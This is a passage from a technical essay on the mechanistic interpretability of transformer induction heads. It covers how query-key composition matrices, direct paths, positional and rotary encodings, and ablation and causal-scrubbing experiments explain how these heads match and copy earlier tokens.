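In the last row, the head copies A with twice the weight it gives B. If its OV circuit copies all tokens equally well, the head raises A's logit more than B's and so favours a second A in a row.

When M's diagonal is 6 and D's is d, each A gets e^(d − 6) times the attention on B, so D takes little attention from B until its diagonal comes close to M's. The same holds in long texts. With 2,048 positions and one earlier A, a diagonal of 12.2 in M puts 0.990 of the attention on B. Adding a diagonal of 6 in D lowers this only to 0.986, whereas a diagonal of 12.2 in D lowers it to 0.332.

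M and D would be equal if the previous-token head copied embeddings without changing them, because W_OV W_E would then equal W_E. More generally, if W_OV multiplied the embeddings by a constant c, M would be c times D, and no choice of query and key weights could strengthen one without the other. The previous-token head therefore has to write its copy in directions that the induction head's key weights can separate from the original embedding.

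Taylor argues that each head writes to a small part of the residual stream, so most heads in different layers can act mostly independently. But he adds that the head dimensions in a layer usually add up to about the width of the stream, as they do here (12 × 64 = 768), so a fair number of heads must interact. An induction head's keys may therefore pick up some of the token embedding as a side effect of reading the copy.

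The off-diagonal entries of D can raise or lower the correct token's share of attention. Elhage and colleagues found that many heads in one-layer models attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, and a second-layer head can do the same through its direct path. If D[A, B] is 2 because B often follows A in the training data, B scores 8 in our example and gets 0.999 of the attention. If C is the usual follower instead, D[A, C] is 2 and B's share falls to 0.975. In ordinary text the usual follower is often the correct token, so measurements on such text overstate how well M matches tokens. On random tokens these entries act as noise.

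D can also provide a resting place, which M couldn't. In the earlier example, adding 3 to column S of M raised the scores of both position 1 and position 2, because S is the recorded predecessor of both. Adding 3 to column S of D instead raises only position 1's score. Position 1 then gets 0.834 of the attention in S A B C D, where nothing matches, and the correct position still gets 0.946 in S A B C A.

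D takes little extra work to compute. In the factored form M = L R, the left factor L holds the queries formed from token embeddings, and D uses the same queries:

D = L (W_K W_E).

Row a of D and row a of M therefore describe the same query compared with two different contributions to the key, so we can compare their entries directly. We could not do this for entries in different rows. The only adjustment is that the right-hand embedding in M should have normalised columns, while neither embedding in D should.

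A large diagonal in D still doesn't prove that the head attends to copies of the current token, because another term can cancel it. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend mainly to the present token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, and they suggest that such heads may delete information from the stream. Suppose a first-layer head of this kind writes −0.9 times the token's embedding at every position. If the direct-path term is 8 at a copy of the current token, the K-composition term through the deleting head is −7.2, and the two add up to 0.8, a tenth of the value in D.

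### A previous-token head that also attends elsewhere

Imperfect attention in the first layer can produce the same symptom as a direct diagonal. Suppose D is zero, but the previous-token head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous position and 0.2 on the current position. In S A B C A, B then scores 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and each A scores 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Attention on B falls from 0.990 to 0.934.

If the stray 0.2 goes to the position two back instead, C scores 1.2 and the A's score 0, which leaves B with 0.951. This is slightly better because it raises the score of only one wrong position. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues studied has stray attention in both directions.

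In a long text, the correct position loses attention mostly because its own score falls. With 2,048 positions and a diagonal of 12.2, putting 0.2 of the attention on the head's own position lowers the correct position's score to 9.76 and its attention from 0.990 to 0.893. The two A's score 2.44 and together get only about 0.001 of the attention, so nearly all of the lost attention goes to the other 2,045 positions.

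Stray attention and a positive direct diagonal both raise the A's scores, so together they draw more attention away from B. In the five-token example, B gets 0.960 of the attention with a direct diagonal of 2 alone and 0.934 with stray attention alone. With both, B scores 4.8, each A scores 3.2, and B's share falls to 0.704. With −1.2 on D's diagonal instead, the A's score 0 and B gets 0.968, so a model could learn a negative direct term to offset the previous-token head's imprecision.

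The stray attention comes from the first head's attention pattern on a particular text, so neither M nor D can show it. We have to run the model to measure it alongside the other terms.

### Component decomposition

Component decomposition computes every entry of the table for a given text. It has four steps.

1. Run the model and store the 14 parts of the stream at each position, along with the standard deviations that the second layer's normalisation divides by.
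2. Multiply each part by the induction head's W_Q and W_K, take the dot product of every query part with every key part, and divide by 8 σ_i σ_j.
3. Add up the 196 terms for each pair of positions and check that the sum equals the score the model computed before the mask and the softmax.
4. For each term, compare its value at matching source positions with its value at the other positions visible from the same query.

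Step 2 assumes that the fixed parts of layer normalisation are already folded into W_Q and W_K. A model with biases needs extra rows and columns for them. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the full set of terms has about 822 million numbers, but the terms for a single query position have only about 401,000.

The check in step 3 catches mistakes we would otherwise miss, such as a wrong transpose of W_OV, but it can't detect mislabelled parts, because swapping two heads' outputs on both sides leaves the sum unchanged.

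Step 4 is necessary because a term's size at the right position is a poor measure of its effect. Suppose a first-layer head attends to the start token from every position, and so writes the same vector at each one. On the key side, this vector adds the same number to all of a query's scores, and the softmax cancels that number however large it is.

Here is the five-token example with a direct diagonal of 2, the stray attention of 0.2 and a constant term of 30.

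| Term | Score at B | Average at the other four positions | Difference | Attention on B without the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token K-composition | 4.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.056 |
| Direct path | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.934 |
| Constant | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.704 |
| All three | 34.8 | 31.6 | 3.2 | |

Ranking terms by their size at the correct position, B, would put the constant term first and miss the direct path. The constant term makes up 86% of the score at B, but removing it leaves the attention at 0.704. Removing the direct path raises the attention to 0.934, even though that path contributes nothing to the score at B.

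On the query side, the same vector would act like the column offsets described earlier, raising the scores of the same source positions for every query. On the key side, the term cancels only if it is still constant after normalisation. If σ_j is 1.0 at one source position and 1.1 at another, a term of 30 at the first becomes about 27.3 at the second. That difference of 2.7 is enough to change the attention substantially, so very large "constant" terms are worth checking.

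Averages over the other positions can also mislead us. In a text of 2,048 tokens with one earlier A, a direct diagonal of 6 adds 6 at two positions and nothing elsewhere, so its average over the 2,047 positions other than the right one is about 0.006. The direct path would look negligible even if it drew as much attention to each A as the right position receives. We should record the likely competitors separately: the current position, earlier copies of the current token, and the start token. A repeated sequence of random tokens is convenient for this because nearly every query in the second copy has exactly one matching position.

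To separate out the direct path, we can subtract its term from every score and recompute the softmax, as in the last column of the table. This shows what the head would attend to without the direct path if everything else stayed the same. The effect of removing a term depends on which other terms are present. In this example, B gains 0.230 when the direct path is removed, but it would gain only 0.030 if previous-token attention were perfect.

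We can also divide the score more finely. Elhage and colleagues expand the score of an induction head in a larger model by token instead of by head, which shows how much each token in the text raises the score through the query or the key. In a model where heads can copy position embeddings, each head's output contains a copied token embedding and a copied position embedding. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) counts these terms for heads applied one after another. After two heads, the stream at a position is a sum of eight embeddings, four of tokens and four of positions, each rotated into its own subspace. A third head could use any of the eight in its query and any in its key, which gives 64 possible pairings.

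Taylor notes that the number of terms in a full expansion grows exponentially with the number of layers. Expanding is therefore useful only if relatively few terms account for most of the total, which he treats as an empirical question.

### Masked diffusion models

Andy Catruna and Emilian Radoi did this kind of decomposition in *Induction in Both Directions*, on six attention-only models that fill in blanked-out tokens. Half of the models have two layers and half have three. Each layer has 16 heads of dimension 32, so an induction head in the second layer reads 18 parts on each side, and its score has 18 × 18 = 324 terms.

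Catruna and Radoi first removed layer normalisation so that the terms would add up with fixed weights. They replaced each standard deviation with a constant, folded the result into the neighbouring matrices and briefly trained the models further. They measured induction by how much a repetition raises the log probability of the right token. The average increase fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in the two-layer models and rose from 4.47 to 4.64 in the three-layer ones. The decomposition therefore describes models that are close to the originals but not identical.

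In these models, the query also needs composition, because every blank has the mask symbol's embedding. With that embedding on the query side, a K-composition term would use the same row of M at every blank, and the direct path would use the same row of D, so each would give its highest scores to the same tokens at every blank.

Suppose the text contains X A Y and later X, a blank and Y. A previous-token head writes a copy of X both at the blank and at the earlier A. An induction head that matches the two copies attends to A, the missing token. In the table for S X A B C X A, the same kind of term directed attention to copies of the current token, one position too early for predicting the next token. Here the model has to recover the token at the current position, so attending to a copy of it is correct. These models can also look ahead, so they have next-token heads that do the same with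 Y.

The decomposition fits this account. The matching term with the induction head's own neighbour head on both sides reached 2.7 to 8.3, while every other term was below 2.4.

These figures measure the size of each term at the right position, not its lead over other positions, so some of the 2.7 to 8.3 could be the same at every position. The selected heads put 0.25 to 0.70 of their attention on the right position. In a sequence of 512 tokens, this would require a lead of 5.1 to 7.1 if all the other positions scored equally. A head whose matching term is only 2.7 must get the rest of its lead from other terms or from negative matching scores at the wrong positions.

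Ablations provide separate evidence that the heads use these paths. Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over texts without repetition. The two-layer models had forward induction scores of 3.5 to 3.9 nats. Ablating the main previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and ablating the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1 nats.

They also built texts in which the left neighbour of the blank supported one answer and the right neighbour supported another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards the left neighbour's.

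The smaller terms matter too. Some first-layer heads attend two positions to the left or right, and ablating one of them reduced performance by only 0.4 to 0.7 nats. But when Catruna and Radoi varied how many tokens around the blank matched the source, the induction score rose from 2.28 nats with one matching neighbour on each side to 4.29 with two, because the extra context sharpened the induction heads' attention. Still, no term outside the main matching one reached 2.4.

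## How are the effects of position separated out?

The answer depends on how a model encodes position. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys, which leaves M unchanged. GPT-2 adds them to the residual stream, where heads can copy them to other positions. Many later models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so M is different for each distance between query and key.

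### Position in queries and keys only

Let p_i be the position vector at position i, and let W_P be the 768 × 2,048 matrix that has these vectors as its columns. Elhage and colleagues used sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and added them immediately before multiplying by W_Q and W_K. Before any scaling, the score is

(x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK x_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j.

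The product x_i^T W_QK x_j contains the 169 terms from the derivation of M. Of the remaining 27 terms, 13 have position on the key side only, 13 on the query side only, and one on both sides. W_V acts on x_j without p_j, so no head can copy a position vector, and M is unchanged.

| Query side | Key side | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| current token | source position | W_E^T W_QK W_P |
| query position | source token | W_P^T W_QK W_E |
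| query position | preceding token | W_P^T W_QK W_OV W_E |
| query position | source position | W_P^T W_QK W_P |

We can compute all of these from thin factors, as with M. The position–position matrix has only 2,048 × 2,048 entries, so we can also write it out in full.

On the query side, p_i acts like a query bias that changes along the text. It can favour the positions after certain tokens, and M doesn't include this column offset. On the key side, p_j acts like a key bias that differs between source positions, so the softmax doesn't cancel it.

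These models add the position vectors after layer normalisation, so the position–position term is divided by 8 but not by σ_i or σ_j, and each mixed term is divided by 8 and only one of σ_i and σ_j. The position vectors must also be multiplied by the original W_Q and W_K, without the normalisation weights folded in.

To read the position–position term, we can use the fact that moving one position along the text turns each sine–cosine pair by a fixed angle. Elhage and colleagues point out that W_QK can therefore select any relative offset by rotating the pairs. If W_QK only rotates and rescales each pair, the term is

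Σ_r a_r cos(ω_r (i − j) + φ_r),

where ω_r is the frequency of pair r, and a_r and φ_r come from the weights. This depends only on the distance i − j. A trained W_QK may also add parts that depend on absolute position. To check, we average the entries of W_P^T W_QK W_P along each line of constant i − j. If the entries on each line stay close to their average, the averages give the head's preference for each distance.

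Such a preference can break ties in M. In S A B C A D A, with a diagonal of 6, M alone gives B and D equal attention. If the position–position term falls by 0.5 with each step back from the query, D gets 0.81 of the attention and B gets 0.18, so the head favours the more recent follower, as the exact task of Sanford and colleagues requires. The same preference reduces attention to distant matches. With 2,048 positions and a diagonal of 12.2, attention to the matching position falls from 0.99 to 0.83 if the positional term is 3 lower there than elsewhere.

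### Position in the residual stream

In GPT-2, a first-layer head reads W_E t_k + p_k and copies both parts. With a perfect previous-token head, the K-composition term is

(W_E t_i + p_i)^T W_QK W_OV (W_E t_(j−1) + p_(j−1)).

When each embedding is written as a token part plus a position part, the K-composition term expands into four terms. The first is the token-to-token entry M[t_i, t_(j−1)]. Two others pair a token with a position, through the matrices W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_P and W_P^T W_QK W_OV W_E. The last pairs the query position with the copied position j − 1, through W_P^T W_QK W_OV W_P, and can act as another preference for certain distances.

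Splitting every first-layer head's output into copied tokens and copied positions gives each side of the score 26 parts instead of 14, so the full table grows from 196 terms to 676. Component decomposition alone leaves the copied tokens and positions together in each head's output. For example, *Induction in Both Directions* treats the position embedding as a separate part, but its main matching term, between two neighbour-head outputs, still includes any position vectors those heads copied.

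Layer normalisation is also harder to account for, because the first layer now normalises the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The same token gets a different scaling factor at different positions, so we can't correct the columns of W_E in advance.

### Matching first and shifting afterwards

Once heads can copy positions, an induction head can work without a previous-token head. A first-layer head attends from the current token to its earlier copy and writes the copy's position vector into the current position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) calls this a duplicate-token head. The induction head then uses a form of Q-composition to shift the copied position forward by one and attend there.

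Ji-An and colleagues compare the two algorithms step by step. Each makes one match by position and one by token, but in opposite orders.

| | K-composition | Q-composition with positions |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer head attends to | the previous position | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It writes | that position's token | that copy's position |
| Induction head matches | the current token with the copied token | the copied position, shifted by one, with the source position |

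For Q-composition, let A be the duplicate-token head's attention pattern and W_OV its output-value matrix. The term is

Σ_k A_ik N[k, j], with N = W_P^T W_OV^T W_QK W_P.

N has a row and a column for every position, and its large entries are at j = k + 1, one step off the diagonal. The duplicate-token head matches the tokens, and its own direct-path matrix has the large diagonal. An induction head can therefore work well even if M is zero.

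Exercise 2 from Transformer Circuits Thread builds this algorithm by hand. We can do the same for S A B C A by placing the quarter-turn positional signal from the earlier hand-built example in the residual stream. The duplicate-token head copies p_2 to the last position. The exercise adds a positional penalty to this head so that it doesn't attend to the current token. The induction head's W_QK rotates p_2 forward by 90° to give p_3, then multiplies it by 6. B then scores 6, the first A and C score 0, and S and the last A score −6. B gets 0.995 of the attention, with no contribution from M.

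The two algorithms behave differently when the current token has more than one earlier copy. Suppose a match scores 12.2 in a 2,048-token text and the current token has two earlier copies. With K-composition, the tokens that follow the two copies each score 12.2 and together get 0.995 of the attention. A duplicate-token head that attends equally to the two copies writes the average of their position vectors, so each following token scores 6.1 and together they get 0.30. The head could avoid this by attending mainly to the most recent copy.

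Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this position-based mechanism in GPT-2, but don't say how many of its induction heads work this way. They note that their own models can't use the mechanism because those models keep position out of the residual stream. Song and colleagues found strong K-composition diagonals in GPT-2, so it may well use both algorithms.

Ji-An and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on a random sequence repeated twice and averaged the attention scores of its strongest induction head, L5H1, by distance from the earlier copy of the current token. Nearby positions scored higher than distant ones, and positions after the copy scored higher than positions before it. They compare this with human free recall, where remembering one word tends to bring back the words studied just after it. But we can't tell from these scores which algorithm the head uses. Neighbouring position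 vectors are similar, which would raise the scores around the target under Q-composition, and a previous-token head that also attends to other tokens would have much the same effect under K-composition.

A more direct test is to swap two position vectors in the induction head's key input only. If we swap p_3 and p_4 in the sequence S A B C A, a head that follows a copied position will move its attention from B to C, while a head that matches the copied token will keep attending to B.

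### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys instead of adding position vectors. It divides the 64 entries of each query and key into 32 pairs and, at position i, rotates pair r by the angle ω_r i. A classic choice is ω_r = 10,000^(−2r/64), with r from 0 to 31. The fastest pair then turns by one radian per position, while the slowest takes about 47,000 positions to make a full turn.

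Let Θ_i be the 64 × 64 matrix that performs these rotations at position i. The score before scaling is

(Θ_i W_Q x_i)^T (Θ_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T Θ_i^T Θ_j W_K x_j.

Turning back by i steps and forward by j steps is the same as turning back by Δ = i − j steps, so Θ_i^T Θ_j = Θ_Δ^T. The two positions therefore affect the score only through their distance, and W_QK becomes W_Q^T Θ_Δ^T W_K. If we substitute this into the K-composition term, we get one matrix for each distance:

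M(Δ) = W_E^T W_Q^T Θ_Δ^T W_K W_OV W_E = L Θ_Δ^T R,

where L and R are the same factors as before. With a perfect previous-token head, the term is M(i − j)[t_i, t_(j−1)].

The values are not rotated, so W_OV is still a single fixed matrix. *RoVE* (2026) notes this and proposes rotating the values too. Heads also can't copy position vectors, which rules out the Q-composition algorithm in the form described above.

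The plain product M is M(0), which applies only when the query attends to its own position. If a block of n tokens repeats immediately, the relevant matrix is M(n − 1). *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes W_QK under rotary encoding as a family of matrices, one for each distance, with the plain product at distance zero. It shows that the rotation adds no rank and can't make a head read new directions in the stream. But the rotation can change how strongly a token matches itself.

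To see by how much, write a diagonal entry as a sum over pairs:

M(Δ)[a, a] = Σ_r c_r cos(ω_r Δ + φ_r).

Here c_r is the length of pair r in token a's query times its length in the key contribution, and φ_r is the angle between the two at distance zero. Suppose all the angles are zero and the diagonal is 6 at distance zero. The table compares a head that uses all 32 pairs equally with one that uses only the slowest eight.

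| Distance Δ | Diagonal with all 32 pairs | Diagonal with the slowest 8 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

The slow pairs keep the match strong at long distances, but eight pairs provide only 16 dimensions. With random codes, this doubles the typical overlap between different tokens from 1/8 to 1/4 of the diagonal, so a head that relies on these pairs to match over long distances is worse at telling tokens apart.

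### Reading the family of matrices

The simplest approach is to compute the same diagonal statistics at several distances, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and plot them. This takes little extra work because L and R don't change with distance, and the non-zero eigenvalues of M(Δ) are those of the 64 × 64 matrix Θ_Δ^T R L.

We could instead average M(Δ) over all the distances in a context. This nearly removes the fast pairs, because their positive and negative values cancel, and leaves the slowest almost unchanged. *SAKI-RoPE* (2026) uses a similar average to compress stored keys, but applies it to the covariance of the queries. A covariance has a rotation on both sides, so averaging spreads its fast pairs evenly over directions instead of reducing them to zero. The average of M(Δ) can be misleading, because a head that matches tokens only within 50 positions would show almost no diagonal in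 it.

How far off is the plain product for real induction heads? Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much W_QK changes with distance. The statistic ρ is the average, over distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, of

‖W_QK(Δ) − W_QK(0)‖_F² / ‖W_QK(0)‖_F².

Bento compared ρ with each head's induction score on repeated random sequences in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7% of heads with the lowest ρ. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest were spread over the lowest 30%.

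So M(0) is probably a better approximation for induction heads than for most other heads. But a low rank doesn't mean the change is small in absolute terms, and ρ covers everything W_QK could read, not just the embeddings and copied tokens that M uses. Bento also notes that ρ responds to parts of W_QK that the softmax cancels.

Work by Sanyal and colleagues indirectly supports using the plain product. They ranked its directions in Llama-2-7B by how strongly each affects the scores and how much real tokens vary along it, then removed the low-ranked ones. Doing this in four layers that the method had flagged as redundant raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.58, while doing it in four unflagged layers raised it to 8.11. The plain product therefore helps identify which directions matter, but the experiment doesn't test whether M(0) and M(1,000) match the same tokens.

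### Distance preferences under rotary encoding

Rotary models have no W_P from which to compute a position–position term, but there is a close counterpart. Split each query into the average query q̄ and a remainder q′_i, and each key into the average key k̄ and a remainder k′_j. The score is then

(q̄ + q′_i)^T Θ_Δ^T (k̄ + k′_j).

The part q̄^T Θ_Δ^T k̄ depends only on distance, so it is the same for all tokens. Without the rotation it would be a constant, which the softmax would cancel. Sanyal and colleagues likewise point out that, under rotary encoding, directions along which all tokens have nearly the same value contribute a bias that varies with distance but is fixed across tokens.

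Previous-token heads can rely almost entirely on this part. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies heads that attend a fixed number of positions back in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before rotation, the queries, the keys or both are nearly the same for every token in these heads. In each model, a single direction accounts on average for more than 90% of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both. The score is then a sum of cosines that depend on the distance between the two tokens, and the fast and medium pairs add up to a peak at the preferred offset.

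The separation is less clean for an induction head because its queries have to differ between tokens. The remainders q′_i and k′_j pass through the same rotation, so the matching part also changes with distance. *LLM Biases* (2026) warns that the exact rotary score mixes distance with amplitudes and phases that depend on content, which makes a purely positional factor hard to isolate. The averages q̄ and k̄ also depend on the texts we average over, so the curve may differ between random tokens and ordinary prose.

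### Controls

We can estimate a head's distance preference in any model by running the model on random tokens without repeats. The softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so we first subtract a reference from each row of pre-softmax scores, such as the row's average over a fixed range of distances. We then average the scores at each distance over many texts and query positions. Token-specific effects largely average out, leaving a baseline for each distance.

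Cheng and colleagues used random text to test whether their fixed-offset heads depend on content. They ran 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens each and left out attention involving the first four positions, because early tokens attract unusually large weights. For most of the heads, average attention at the fixed offset stayed above half its value on ordinary prompts. But a head needed an average of only 0.1 to be included, so many of them may be far from the perfect previous-token head that the formula M(i − j)[t_i, t_(j−1)] assumes.

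For the induction head itself, we should vary the gap between repeats. The text can be a block of 25 random tokens, then g random filler tokens, then the same block again. For each token in the second copy except the last, the right source position is 24 + g positions back. We can change g without moving the queries by moving filler from between the two copies to the front of the text. If the head matches tokens rather than attending at a fixed offset, its attention will shift to the new source position.

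At each gap g, we also run a control text with fresh random tokens in place of the first copy. Subtracting the control's average score at the same query position and distance removes the distance preference and leaves the effect of the match. Under rotary encoding, we can plot this difference against 24 + g to see how the effect weakens with distance, and compare the curve with the diagonal of M(24 + g) computed from the weights.

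## Does the diagonal explain what the head does on real text?

A large diagonal in M shows that the weights contain a matching rule. It doesn't show whether this rule produces the head's attention on a given text, or whether that attention improves the model's predictions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which extends the composition score to every pair of components in seven models, similarly distinguishes the channels that the weights permit from the traffic that a text sends through them. To measure the traffic, we have to change part of the model's computation while it runs and see how this affects its predictions.

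### Removing the match from the keys

The most direct test removes the previous-token head's output from the induction head's keys and leaves everything else alone. Let h_j be the vector that the previous-token head writes at position j, and let h̄ be the average of such vectors over texts without repeats. We run the model, record the induction head's scores, and change each one to

s′_ij = s_ij − x_i^T W_QK (h_j − h̄) / (8 σ_i σ_j).

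We then recompute the softmax, let the head copy from wherever it now attends, and measure the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. In S A B C A, with a diagonal of 6 and no other terms, attention on B falls from 0.990 to 0.2.

Subtracting h_j − h̄ instead of h_j preserves the part of the previous-token head's output that is common to all positions, so the edited keys stay closer to those that occurred in training. Keeping σ_j at its recorded value stops the edit from rescaling the other terms.

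This edit removes the previous-token head's whole column from the table of terms, including terms where another first-layer head supplies the query. To remove only M's term, we replace x_i with W_E t_i. If the loss then rises much less, the induction head must be matching the copied token mostly with something other than the current token's plain embedding.

Deleting the whole previous-token head is a less specific test, because the head's output also reaches the induction head's queries and values, the other second-layer heads and the logits. A higher loss could come from any of these. Deleting the induction head shows that its output matters, but not why it attends where it does. The pattern-preserving ablation of Olsson and colleagues removes a head's output but holds all attention patterns at their original values, so it would miss K-composition, which acts only by changing a later head's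 attention pattern.

The test also needs suitable text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and defines the induction gain as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. We can then report the share of this gain that an edit removes. But when the block length is fixed, a head can find the right position by always attending the same distance back. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) therefore varies the distance between repeats and measures how well a fixed distance still predicts the next token. The best fixed distance is right for 6.5% of tokens, while random guessing is right for 0.8% and the trained models do far better than both.

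### Keeping the path instead of removing it

The closest published experiment, in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), does the reverse. It uses a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one clear previous-token head and two induction heads. The experiment runs chosen paths on the real text and all other paths on an unrelated text. A score of 0% means the result is as far from the original model's as it would be if the induction heads received only the unrelated text, and 100% means the loss is unchanged on every token.

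When the keys could use only the previous-token head's output, the model reached 53.3%. When the queries could use only the current token's embedding, it reached 48.7%. With both restrictions in place and the values limited to the source token's embedding, it reached 28.2%.

These figures measure whether a path is sufficient, while the edit above measures whether it is necessary. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vote among identical voters, where any majority is enough to decide the result. Similarly, if two first-layer heads supplied the preceding token equally well, either one could be enough to preserve the match, and removing one might have no effect. So we can't infer from the 53.3% how much the loss would rise if we removed this path.

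*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) does remove individual connections from the 305-edge graph of a two-layer model of the same size, setting each to zero or to its value on a corrupted text. But the aim is to find a small set of connections that preserves the model's predictions, so the result is a circuit rather than a measurement of this one path.

Most other evidence comes from deleting whole heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that deleting eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, lowered accuracy on synthetic repeats from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after deleting matched random heads. In OLMo 1B, another model of that size, deleting previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 1.00% to zero, while deleting random heads raised it to 2.20%. Because both models rarely copied correctly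 even with all heads intact, the experiment provides little evidence about how much the match contributes when a model copies well.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses a stronger baseline. In GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head has the highest K-composition score with all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of those five heads with their averages removed 60.8% of the induction gain. The paper also used the weights to pick out a group of 30 heads that includes these five, and replacing their outputs in the same way removed 94.7%. The median for random groups of the same size was 1.9%. The weights were therefore a good guide to which heads matter, though the experiment doesn't isolate the route through the keys.

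### How much of the loss does the simple account recover?

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction on what appears to be the same two-layer model. They used causal scrubbing, which replaces every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its counterpart from another text. They ran the test on ordinary web text and kept only predictions that follow tokens for which induction tends to help. The intact model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on another text. The table shows how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

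| What the induction heads may use | Queries restricted | Keys restricted | Values restricted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current embedding for queries, preceding token through the previous-token head for keys, source embedding for values | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| The same tokens through every first-layer head, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
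| Also the real attention patterns of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

M depends on the restrictions on queries and keys in the first row. Restricting the query does more damage than restricting the keys, so the simple account's weakest assumption is that the query is just the current token's embedding. The three heads in the last row account for much of this damage. When a first-layer head attends to copies of the current token, it writes a transformed version of that token's embedding, and the induction head's query also depends on this output.

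We can build this correction into the matrix. If first-layer head g puts a share a_g of its attention on the current token or its copies, the corrected matrix is

(W_E + Σ_g a_g W_OV^g W_E)^T W_QK W_OV W_E,

apart from normalisation. Its rows are still current tokens and its columns are still preceding tokens. The three-token refinement can't be absorbed in this way, because the score then depends on more than one pair of tokens.

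The final, more specific hypothesis recovered 89%. It treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token. It also let the previous-token head's attention depend only on whether a position was typical. For example, after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks, that head often attended to a token other than the previous one.

How much a hypothesis recovers also depends on how we count errors. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so a lower loss on one token can offset a higher loss on another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prevent this by averaging the absolute change in loss on each token. One of their texts mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The restricted model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss there. Comparing average losses would count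 this as an improvement, although the restricted model behaves less like the original.

With their stricter measure, adding longer contexts and extra first-layer paths brought the share explained to 55.2%. Most of the next improvement came from a behaviour they call parroting, in which one of the two induction heads also attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, regardless of the current token. Letting that head's keys depend on the source token raised the share to 73.5%. In our terms, parroting is a set of column offsets in the direct-path matrix D, so it would not appear in M.

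### What remains in dispute

Another researcher argued to Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, that the causal scrubbing results were evidence that induction heads do an unknown amount of other work by other mechanisms. Olah replied that the refinements mostly gave a more precise account of the same behaviour. The framework had described K-composition on a single token as the "minimal way to create an induction head" and also gave the term for matching two tokens, so he and his colleagues had always expected longer matches.

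He conceded that they had misunderstood the particular heads in their two-layer model because of the software error. He said his main evidence that induction was these heads' primary job came from informally inspecting many examples. The other researcher then agreed that the scrubbing results did not really bear on that question.

Olah's point about longer contexts seems right, and nobody in the exchange contested it. We still don't know how much these heads do without matching. Parroting is one example, though Olah regards induction heads as a kind of copying head and so doesn't find some general copying surprising. Whether parroting counts as part of induction depends on the definition, but M describes only the matching. For the two heads that Redwood tested, the account that M assumes recovers about a third of their benefit on text chosen to favour induction.

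### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Interventions can also show what the matching step needs in order to form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences with two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to look back in the sequence to give the repeated character's label.

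Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, while the model picked between the two labels at random, and then rose to almost 100%. To find out why, Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into a previous-token step, a matching step and a copying step, and fixed some of these in their finished form from the start of training. With the previous-token and copying steps fixed, the model learned the matching step smoothly. With only the copying step fixed, the loss still had a short plateau and then dropped rapidly. The long plateau therefore seems to come from the steps depending on one another, not from matching being hard to learn by itself.

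Increasing the number of characters slowed learning of the matching step but not the copying step, while increasing the number of labels slowed only the copying step. Characters correspond to M's rows and columns here, so when there are more characters, the model must tell more of them apart to match them. The trained model also matched characters it had never seen, which fits the linear rule described earlier better than a stored list of pairs.

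The same experiments show why deleting a single head can be misleading. Deleting the strongest of the eight second-layer heads reduced accuracy by only one or two percentage points, yet that head alone could reach about 98%. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. So if the edit to the keys barely raises the loss, we should repeat it with all the previous-token heads removed from the keys together.

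### When a token has occurred several times

M gives the same score to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current token, so on its own it gives each follower attention in proportion to how often it has followed that token. If A has been followed by B three times and by C once, and no other term distinguishes the four positions, B gets three quarters of the attention that goes to matches and C gets one quarter.

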